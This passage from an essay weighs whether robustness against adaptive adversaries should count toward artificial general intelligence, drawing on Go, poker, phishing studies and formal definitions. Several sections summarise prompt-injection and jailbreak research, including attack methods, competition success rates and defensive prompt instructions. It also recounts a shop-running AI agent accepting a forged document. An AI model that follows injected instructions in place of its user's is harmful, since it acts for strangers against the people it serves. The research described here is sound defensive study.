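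The thought experiment also helps separate intelligence from circumstances. A perfect simulation of Carlsen would play chess as well as he does, but an attacker could learn its habits by restarting it whenever the attacker lost. The simulation would be just as intelligent as Carlsen but much easier to exploit. An attacker's ability to restart a system or read its internal outputs is therefore part of the system's circumstances.

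### Memory, advice and variety

The most important other difference between people and frozen models is that people can learn after someone cheats them. The real Carlsen would probably change his play after losing twice to the same idea, whereas a frozen program would keep losing to it. Most accounts of intelligence include learning from experience, and Chollet's makes it central. But a model may fail to learn because its developer erases its memory between conversations, so a tester who wants to measure the ability itself has to let the system keep what it has seen. Even then it may not learn, as when Claudius went back to offering discounts despite its notes.

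People don't always learn from being fooled either. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Employees who received training failed only 1.7% less often than those who didn't. About 10% of employees clicked a bad link in the first month, and by the eighth month more than half had clicked at least one. If every employee had the same 10% chance of clicking each month, 57% would have clicked at least once by then (1 − 0.9^8). This suggests that people can behave much like a frozen system when each attack looks new and mistakes have no consequences for them, although the emails varied in difficulty, so the result doesn't prove that nobody learned.

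People can also ask for advice. A relative or bank clerk may recognize a scam that the victim doesn't, which is why fraudsters often insist on secrecy. Volunteers in the experiments with squares and images had no one to ask, so those experiments may underestimate how well people resist manipulation in daily life. Whether anyone is available to ask depends on circumstances, but recognizing when to ask takes judgment. Claudius and its AI boss didn't recognize that they should ask when they saw the forged document.

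Finally, people vary, so a trick that fools one shopkeeper may fail on the next. But a trick that reliably fools an AI agent will fool every identical copy in the same situation. If one model ran 1,000 shops, an attacker could take weeks to find a single trick and then use it in all of them. Running more copies makes attacks on the model more profitable but doesn't make the agent less intelligent, so this difference is also one of circumstance.

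The difference in variety is a matter of degree. Veerabadran and colleagues found some images that influenced separate groups of participants in the same direction, and the adversary trained on one group of people worked on another. Models from different developers can also share flaws. Several leading Go programs had trouble with ladders, a basic tactic in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, until their developers added specific countermeasures.

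A fair test would make conditions as equal as possible for people and AI agents. The attacker would get the same number of attempts on each, in one continuing relationship that the target would remember, and both targets could keep notes and consult a colleague. If the agent still fell for many more tricks than people did, that would be evidence of weaker judgment. If the gap disappeared once the agent could remember its earlier encounters, the cause would be how its developer had set it up.

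## What the cases have in common and whether robustness grows with capability

The table compares the six cases. It lists the attackers' effort in different units because they used different resources, from weeks of computation to a few minutes of conversation.

| Case | Attacker | Access | Does the target adapt? | Cost of the attack | What fails | Did repairs hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
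| Poker programs | Professionals; a test program | Professionals see only the play; the test program reads the strategy | Libratus did overnight; the others did not | Up to 20 days of play, or heavy computation | Competence | In limit hold'em, yes; elsewhere nobody can prove it |
| Go programs | A trained adversary, then amateurs | Unlimited runs of a copy | No | For KataGo, mostly 5% to 26% of its training computation; little to copy | Competence | Against known attacks, but new variants won |
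| Jailbroken language models | Experts and the public | Endless fresh conversations; some testers see more | The model doesn't; its developer does | Minutes to many hours of expert work | Mostly policy | Against known attacks, but testers found others |
| Shopkeeping agents | Employees and reporters | Conversation, for days or months | It keeps notes but repeats mistakes | A long chat or a forged document | Competence | Partly |
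| Turing tests and puzzles | Interrogators; puzzle designers | A short chat; scores and recordings | Between versions, through its developer | Minutes for a chat; months or years for a new puzzle set | Competence, or skill at imitation | For each puzzle version so far |
| People | Fraudsters and experimenters | Usually a few tries, with no restarts | Yes, but unevenly | An email or a phone call | Competence | Phishing training barely helped |

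Go programs and language models failed in much the same way. Attackers looked for inputs that ordinary use rarely produces, so the systems had little training on them. The systems stayed fixed between repairs, so an input that worked once tended to keep working. After every repair, attackers could study the new version and search again.

The other cases lack parts of this pattern. The abstraction-based poker programs lost money on ordinary hands, and customers commonly ask shops for discounts. Cepheus plays a fixed strategy, as KataGo does, but it has almost no weakness to find. People can learn from experience, yet many still fall for familiar frauds.

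The outcome may depend most on whether the machine or its human adversary adapts last. Libratus could revise its strategy each night of its match, and AI companies can keep improving their models until they pass the current version of ARC-AGI. The machine succeeded in both cases, but this is only weak evidence, since Libratus might have won without the revisions and ARC-AGI's puzzles have no opponent who reacts during play.

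The cases each cover too few systems to show whether more capable systems are generally harder to exploit, and the comparisons within them conflict. KataGo lost less often when it searched longer, and jailbreaks that once took experts minutes later took hours. But a Go transformer became more vulnerable to one adversary as its play improved, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than their predecessors.

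Much of the dispute over the definition depends on whether robustness rises reliably with general capability. If it does, a separate requirement for robustness adds little. Several studies have compared enough models to test this.

### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied model size while keeping the task and the attack the same. They trained two families of language model, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion), to classify text, for example to recognize spam or decide whether a film review was positive.

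Their main attack adds ten tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a text and uses the model's parameters to find tokens that change its answer. The researchers attacked only texts that the model had already classified correctly, which kept ordinary mistakes out of the results.

Size alone was an unreliable defense. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth the size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference on spam, where the smallest and largest Pythia models both scored at least 98%.

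Howe and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model, adds the successful attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and repeats the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because they need more of it to process each example.

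Larger models also generalized better. After training against tokens at the end of a text, they resisted tokens inserted 90% of the way through, while small models improved much less. But no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. A person who had learned to ignore gibberish at the end of an email would presumably ignore it at the start too.

Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against spam classifiers, and how that amount changes as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the attacker's computation grew roughly as a power of the defender's, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size they studied.

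Attackers nevertheless needed more resources overall against larger models. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more resources than defending it. This is a long extrapolation, because the models were small and only sorted text into categories. It also assumes that the defender trains the model against attacks, so it gives no reason to expect size alone to make a model robust.

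### More time to think

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer before it replies. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes models harder to attack. They used two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them specifically against the attacks.

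In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, give an answer one too high, or multiply the correct answer by seven. Some attacks filled the space with many examples of the wrong behavior. In others, a second AI model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most tests with malicious instructions on a web page.

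This is the best evidence that a general improvement can bring robustness with it, because longer reasoning also helps with ordinary problems. But there were several exceptions:

- **Ambiguous rules.** When the attacker could rephrase a harmful request, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues think many of these answers didn't break the model's rules, because the attacker had removed the harmful intent and asked for information with legitimate uses.
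- **"Think less" attacks.** One prompt made the model reason for a shorter time, which left it easier to fool. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- **"Nerd sniping".** Sometimes a model got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones.
- **Attacks that need a capable victim.** A little more reasoning sometimes made an attack more successful at first. A model has to be able to multiply its answer by seven before anyone can trick it into doing so.

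Human attackers also succeeded less often when the model reasoned for longer, but the difference was only enough to delay a determined attacker. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with almost no difference between the three middle levels.

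Later work suggests that the effect of reasoning on robustness depends on a model's earlier training and on attackers' access, as well as on the model's general ability. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training, and that differences in model size don't explain the result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can benefit too. But when they exposed the reasoning steps to attackers, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

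### Two public competitions

Large competitions test many commercial models against people who adapt their attacks. The two competitions below took place on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and both included prompt injection. A successful prompt injection is closer to a failure of competence than most jailbreaks are, because the agent follows a stranger's instructions instead of its user's.

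*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their instructions in 44 simulated jobs, such as managing medical records or selling drugs at regulated prices. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Participants got all 22 models to misbehave in every way the organizers had specified.

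The organizers then replayed some of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single attempt caused violations in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models.

More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but with so many exceptions that Zou and colleagues saw little or no consistent relationship. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and much more capable, but not correspondingly more robust. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Zaremba's tests may have been more favorable to reasoning because they marked the untrusted text clearly and gave the model simple rules.

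A second contest set attackers the harder goal of making an agent carry out a harmful action without giving the user any sign of it in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

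Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on models with higher scores, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for robustness than its raw capability.

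That conclusion is plausible, but with only 13 models, a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a strong correlation. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. A test of scientific knowledge is also a narrow measure of general capability. Within the Claude family, where the training is presumably more alike, the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5.

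The contest also showed that robustness to prompt injection behaves somewhat like a single quantity. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Go players can't be ranked this simply, because a beginner can beat the adversary that beats KataGo.

### Newer models against stronger attackers

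Models have improved quickly since these contests. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, less than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition platform worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But in *INFUSE* (2026), another prompt-injection benchmark, attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs across the models tested.

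These replays used attacks that people had devised against earlier models. To test newer models against attacks designed for them, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an automated attacker that adapts. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and see one another's best attempts. Each agent gets 20 tries, for a total of 320.

The tests involve 100 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The attacker can add text to the booking system's reply and tries to make the agent record particular blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health app. The unwanted action is usually harmless by design, so that the tests measure whether a model can tell its user's instructions from other people's. A model that refuses to send passwords to a stranger may do so only because it recognizes that the action is dangerous.

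The table shows the share of tasks in which the model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
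| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looks perfectly robust against the weaker attacker but fails a third of the tasks against the stronger one. A robustness score therefore goes out of date as attackers improve, even if the model never changes. One way to allow for this is to have each Gemini model attacked by a copy of itself. When the attacker gets 150 tries, resistance is 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7, 73% for 3.8 and 87% for 4 Argon. In this family, defense has improved faster than attack overall, though not steadily.

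The last three models, which anyone can download, do well on standard capability tests but resisted almost none of the attacks. This is evidence against a simple link between capability and robustness. The comparison with Gemini isn't entirely even, because Kurakin and colleagues prepared the attacker's list of strategies by running the attack against an older Gemini model. If anything, that should have made Gemini easier to attack.

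These figures probably overstate the danger to ordinary users because Google DeepMind switched off the separate defenses that normally surround its Gemini models. With those defenses on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a weaker attacker given 25 tries succeeded in only 6 of 80 tasks from an older benchmark.

The same three open models score very well on a fixed test. The company Reflection's report on its own open model, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), includes a test with one unchanging message, written as if it came from the user, that asks for something harmful, such as forwarding a security code. The message fooled Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none of 949 attempts, and GLM-5.3 in about one. Some of the difference from Google DeepMind's results must come from the harmful goals, which are easier to recognize. But Reflection warns that its test doesn't measure robustness to attackers who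 adapt.

Reflection also tested agents against an AI-simulated user who starts with a legitimate request and works toward a harmful one, changing tactics along the way. Newer models did much better than older ones from the same developer. The share of conversations in which the agent took harmful steps fell from 23.3% for Kimi K2.6 to 7.0% for Kimi K3, and from 52.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 4.4% for V4.1 Flash, the lowest of the 13 models in this test. V4.1 Flash also improved on V4 Flash against the fixed injection message, which had worked against the older model in 17.9% of attempts. Yet Google DeepMind's adaptive attacker beat V4.1 Flash in almost every task, so good results on both of Reflection's tests didn't mean it could resist adaptive prompt injection.

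### Better models or better defenses?

Comparisons between model generations can't easily separate general improvement from deliberate defense, because developers work on both at once. OpenAI's work on prompt injection shows how large the deliberate part can be. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward for making a defender fail, and a defender earns one for resisting and still finishing its user's task. As each side improves, the other trains against stronger opponents.

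This training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest runs for improving models after their initial training. The resulting attacker found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and outperformed human testers on tasks from a 2025 competition. It also successfully attacked a real vending machine run by AI. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker versions to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model to date against prompt injection. GPT-5.6 was also more capable than its predecessors, but because OpenAI had trained its models against these attackers, the rise in robustness it reports can't be credited to capability alone.

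A defense can change the results without changing the model. Reflection added a short instruction telling agents to treat whatever their tools return as information, never as orders. In one of its two tests, this cut the fixed attack's success rate on an open model called Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%, with no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. An adaptive attacker might well get around the instruction, as Nasr and colleagues did with similar defenses.

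General capability still matters, mainly because it makes deliberate defenses work better. Larger models learned from fewer attacks in Howe's experiments, and longer reasoning helped most in models that already had some robustness. This also fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger versions of Qwen2.5 were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. The versions they tested had already had safety training, so the difference may not come from size alone. Capability also helps attackers, as Gemini 4 Argon's success in attacking its predecessors shows.

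On this evidence, requiring robustness would not be redundant. We can't tell from a high capability score whether a system can withstand an adaptive attacker unless we also know what its developer trained it to resist. Robustness is still partly related to capability, but nobody has measured the relationship cleanly in frontier models. That would require training models of different sizes against the same attacks, as Howe and colleagues did with small classifiers, and then letting equally skilled attackers study each one.

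## Arguments for and against requiring robustness

A capability score doesn't predict how a system will do against an adaptive attacker, so requiring robustness would change which systems count as AGI. Arguments for the requirement draw on evolution, decision theory and formal definitions of intelligence. Arguments against it are that very intelligent systems can have odd weaknesses, and that a worst-case standard would disqualify people too.

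### Achieving goals among opponents

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Many environments contain people who gain when the agent fails. An agent that loses to them achieves its goals in fewer environments and is, to that extent, less intelligent. On this argument, the definition already includes robustness, so a separate clause is unnecessary.

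Legg and Hutter's formula makes it possible to check how much robustness the definition includes. The agent, π, and its environment, μ, take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect, which never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

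The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favor agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment.

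The sum includes opponents, since an opponent is a kind of environment. But an opponent built to beat one particular system usually takes a long program to describe. If its description is 100 bits longer than that of some simple environment, its weight is less than 10^−30 times as large, and the network that beat KataGo would probably need far more than 100 extra bits. A system could therefore lose every game to such opponents and keep almost all of its score. A general learning program that starts with no information about the system and finds its weaknesses during play may be much shorter, and so have more weight.

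The weights also depend on the programming language that testers use to measure the descriptions. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, and Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) shows that the measure is biased unless something constrains the choice. In a language with a short command for "find this agent's weakness and use it", adversaries would count heavily. Other critics object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects simplicity as a basis for the weights, and *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that in most environments all agents would get the same score. The formula therefore leaves whoever sets the weights to decide how much adversaries should matter.

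Some kinds of attacker access also fit Legg and Hutter's formula badly. Its environments react only to what the agent does, according to Alexander et al., who propose a similar measure of how well agents reflect on their own behavior. An attacker who can restart a frozen system, or try moves on a copy first, also reacts to what the system would have done. A tester could write a copy of one particular agent into an environment, but the environment's description would then usually be about as long as the agent's own program, so the environment's weight in the formula would be negligible.

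Legg and Hutter also distinguish an intelligent choice from a successful one. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No", so an intelligent player will still be saying "Yes" at the thirteenth note. When he does, the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived, but the intelligent player made the better choice given what he knew.

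The same reasoning excuses a system that falls for a new trick once, but not one that keeps falling for it. If the questioner merely took back all the money at the thirteenth "Yes" and offered another game, an intelligent player would soon learn to say "No" at that point.

### Measures that include other agents

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted opponents to play a larger part in the definition of intelligence. He argues in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that a realistic environment includes competitors who gain by reducing the agent's rewards. He models this as a game in which a predictor and an evader simultaneously choose 0 or 1 in each round. The predictor wins a round if the digits match, and it has "learned" an evader if it wins every round from some point onward.

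Hibbard later based a measure of intelligence on this game, and *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) describes and extends that measure. It sorts evaders into levels by how quickly their computing time grows as the game goes on. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. This is a worst-case standard, since one failure rules out a level, but it limits the opponents' resources.

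Alexander and Hibbard prove that for any given level, some predictor can reach it. Their predictor simulates a growing list of possible evader programs and predicts the evader's next move using the first program that matches all its past moves. Each wrong program can cause at most one mistake, because that mistake rules it out. KataGo could not learn this way from losing a ring of stones, because its parameters were frozen.

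Hibbard also proves that no predictor or evader can be safe against every opponent. For any limit on the predictors' computing time, some evader with more time can escape all of them by simulating them and choosing the opposite digit. The only general protection is to choose digits truly at random, which wins half the rounds against any opponent, like the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors. A definition that required robustness without stating the attacker's resources would therefore be impossible to meet.

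No program can calculate the measure, or even decide in every case which of two predictors scores higher. Alexander and Hibbard also accept that an AI might be very intelligent in other ways and still predict sequences badly.

Other researchers came to the same question after early tests based on ideas like Legg and Hutter's gave people about the same scores as fairly simple programs. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) suggests that one possible reason is that the tests rarely contained other agents, so they hardly measured social intelligence. In the prototype, the two characters that handed out rewards and penalties just repeated a fixed series of moves.

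Adding opponents to an intelligence test creates a circular problem, because a game's difficulty depends on how intelligent the opponents are, and testers would have to measure that first. The Darwin-Wallace distribution, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss, is a theoretical solution. It starts with mostly very simple agents in random environments. An agent's chance of dying depends on its past rewards, and new agents come from the population that earlier rounds produced. Over the generations, agents have to cope with increasingly capable other agents. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that the full process seems too demanding to compute.

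Testing an agent against an evolved population of other agents would measure how well it does among its peers rather than against someone who has studied it. KataGo trained against copies of itself and became superhuman at Go without learning to protect groups of stones that form a ring. A more varied population might have exposed this weakness, but evolution wouldn't necessarily produce an opponent that exploits it.

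The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave a biological reason to treat dealing with opponents as central to intelligence. In his 1976 essay "The Social Function of Intellect", he argued that apes and monkeys seem cleverer than they need to be to find food. Their harder problem is living with companions who have their own plans and respond to every move, as in chess. If intellect evolved to solve that problem, a mind that any rival can manipulate fails at what intellect is for.

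But the origin of a trait doesn't define it. Feathers probably evolved before flight, and ostriches have feathers even though they can't fly. People also count skill at mathematics as intelligence, although it has little to do with outwitting rivals. And if Humphrey is right, deceivers and their targets evolved together, so neither side should be immune to the other. The fraud figures are consistent with this. His thesis supports asking whether a machine resists manipulation about as well as people do, but not whether it resists all manipulation.

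### Sure losses and predictable errors

Decision theorists have long treated some kinds of exploitability as proof of irrationality. Suppose a woman believes there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

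A money pump likewise exploits inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers cocoa to tea, coffee to cocoa and tea to coffee might pay a cent for each swap to a drink she likes better. After three swaps she has her tea back and is three cents poorer, and the trader can start again.

These arguments fit the Go case in one respect, since in both the attacker benefits from knowing how the victim will behave. The bookmaker needn't know more about the weather than his customer, and the amateur who beats KataGo needn't be better at Go in general.

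Freedom from Dutch books and money pumps is too weak a test of general intelligence, though, because a perfectly consistent agent can still believe a forged letter from the board. It is also too strong, because people are generally intelligent even though they often have inconsistent beliefs and preferences. Most people caught in a money pump would notice on the second cycle that they were paying for nothing, and stop. That ability seems closer to what a definition of general intelligence should require than perfect consistency does.

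*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) proposes that even an agent that is very successful at achieving its goals may have decision-theoretic weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. The hypothesis would be false if developers could rarely or never build an AGI with such obvious flaws. Evidence from KataGo can't settle this because KataGo isn't general. But if the hypothesis is right, a definition that excluded every exploitable agent would leave out some of the most capable systems anyone could build.

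Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a standard under which an agent is "efficient" relative to an observer if it makes no errors that the observer can predict and use. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* applies this to both beliefs and actions. An agent with efficient beliefs always has a model of the world at least as accurate as that of any person or human institution. If its actions are efficient, people can't expect to think of a better strategy for its goals with the options it has. Similarly, a stock price may turn out to be badly wrong, but an ordinary investor can't tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. If they could, they could make money from it.

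Efficiency describes KataGo's failure well. An amateur who watches it ignore a threatened ring of stones can foresee the mistake and name a better move, so KataGo isn't efficient relative to the amateur in that position, although it is far stronger in almost every other. An efficient player can still make mistakes that the amateur couldn't foresee, or lose through bad luck.

Efficiency is still too much to ask of a human-level AGI. A fraudster can predict the way many well-educated people will respond to a fake security alert, so people aren't efficient relative to one another. Efficiency makes more sense as a requirement for the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, where a system has to outperform everyone.

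### Blind spots and optical illusions

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the most developed argument against treating odd failures as evidence of low intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general the wider the range of both. Because there are a huge number of goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, they think any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. One scoring model could rate a system at 3.56, and an equally plausible one could give a very different result.

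Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". AI systems have a different structure and history from people, so we should expect them to be superhuman at some tasks and to make mistakes on others that few people would make. They apply this to image classifiers, which attackers can fool with changes that people can't see. Some critics take such errors as proof that classifiers don't understand what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments from 2019 in which the classifiers responded consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice.

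One argument against requiring robustness is that the mistakes adversaries induce, on their own, reveal only blind spots, which people have too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and no one concludes that humans lack general intelligence, even though these errors might look silly to a creature that didn't share them.

The comparison to optical illusions is fair for a mistake in a single picture, but less clearly so for a failure that an opponent can produce at will. Illusions are repeatable too, since anyone can draw two equal lines with arrowheads that make one look longer, and the effect works every time. But a person who knows about the illusion can measure the lines and act on the measurement, even though one still looks longer. KataGo based its next move on its misjudgment of the ring, and it lost the next game in the same way.

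Large, vulnerable rings are rare in KataGo's ordinary games, but an opponent who can steer almost any game toward one beats KataGo most of the time. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, KataGo then fails in every environment that contains such an opponent, so its range is narrower than its ordinary results suggest.

They reply that a narrower range along one dimension doesn't cancel a system's abilities along others, and they warn against judging general intelligence by success or failure at any single task. This is a good argument against the claim that one exploit disproves general intelligence, but it isn't a reason to leave exploits out of a description of what a system can do. A universal weakness in an agent that reads email, browses the web and makes purchases would also be hard to call a failure on a "small range of tasks", because an attacker could use it in all of them.

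### One bad task

One mathematical objection is that worst-case scores are unstable. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) considers a definition that requires a system to reach some minimum score on every task in a set. Adding one task chosen by an adversary can lower the system's worst score to zero, however well it does on the rest. If a system averages 0.9 on 1,000 tasks and its worst score is 0.6, one added failure lowers the average only to 0.8991 but the worst score to 0, even though the system hasn't changed. Such a definition would treat a system that fails one task the same as a system that fails every task.

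Majumdar instead defines a system as an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how often each one occurs, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources. This is a strong argument against an unlimited worst-case requirement, but not against requiring robustness, which is one of the nine conditions in Majumdar's own definition. The person applying the definition lists the permitted changes to a task, such as rewording it or adding noise. For each change, the system's score may fall by more than a set amount on only a small share of tasks. For example, the definition might require that rewording lower the score by no more than 0.1 on at least 95% of tasks.

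Whether robustness to adversaries is required then depends on which changes are on the list. Majumdar mentions mild ones, but a list could also include replacing the usual opponent with one trained against this system. The mathematics does not settle whether that change belongs there.

Majumdar also presents a theorem called "Impossibility of Universal Robustness". Under this theorem, the condition fails if any permitted change makes the system do much worse on any positive share of tasks. The proof works only if the definition tolerates no failures. If rewording causes a large drop in performance on 1% of tasks and the definition tolerates such drops on 5%, the system still passes.

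Another of his results describes adversaries better. Suppose a system is allowed to fail up to 5% of the time and always fails one particular task. If that task grows to 6% of the tasks the system meets, the system no longer qualifies as generally intelligent. An adversary can cause this by making a rare task common. Majumdar also proves that if someone can choose how often each task occurs, the lowest average score they can force is the system's score on its worst task. So the average case and the worst case are two ends of a scale, and a system's position on it depends on how much its opponents control which tasks it meets.

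### Two scores instead of one

*The Hawk Effect*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes its title from systems that are superhuman in a complex domain but collapse against an opponent trained to beat them. The paper recommends measuring machine intelligence in at least two dimensions: competence on standard tasks, adjusted for the domain, and how much work an adaptive adversary has to do to make the system fail. It proposes an Adversarial Work Criterion for the second.

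Measuring robustness by the effort needed to make a system fail prevents one bad task from determining the score. A system with a single weakness that takes a year to find scores much better than one that anybody can break in a minute, though both have a worst-case score of zero. Researchers already use similar measures, such as the computation needed to attack KataGo as a share of the computation used to train it, or the hours an expert spends developing a universal jailbreak.

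Work is harder to measure on a single scale than it might seem from the proposal, because computation, expert hours and numbers of attempts don't convert neatly into one another. Discovering an attack can also take far more work than reusing it, as with the cyclic attack in Go. A useful robustness score would have to include both amounts.

Two scores also leave open which of two systems is better overall. Suppose Agent A scores 0.9 in ordinary encounters and 0 under attack, while Agent B scores 0.7 and 0.6. If p is the share of encounters that are attacks, A averages 0.9(1 − p) and B averages 0.7(1 − p) + 0.6p. B's average is higher only when p is above 0.25.

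| Share of encounters that are attacks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.65 |

A is better when attacks make up less than a quarter of encounters, and B is better when they make up more. A research assistant that reads only trusted files might rarely meet an attacker, while an agent that approves refunds might meet many. Combining the two scores into one "level of intelligence" requires assuming a value for p, the share of encounters that are attacks, and a different value can reverse the ranking.

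The table overstates A's performance because it assumes that both agents are attacked equally often, when attackers seek out agents they can exploit. If attacks make up 40% of A's encounters because of its reputation, but only 5% of B's because it resists them, A averages 0.54 and B about 0.70. A survey of today's encounters would therefore underestimate how much robustness matters, since an agent that nobody has yet learned to exploit attracts few attackers.

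Game theory can supply weights without a survey, but they may be strange. *Re-evaluating evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which treats the choice of agent as a game and weights each agent by how often an equilibrium strategy would pick it. KataGo beats a beginner, the beginner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. If every win were certain, each would get a weight of one third and all three would tie. Few people would accept that KataGo and a beginner are equally good at Go. It seems better to publish both scores and let readers apply the value of p that fits their situation.

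### A human-parity clause

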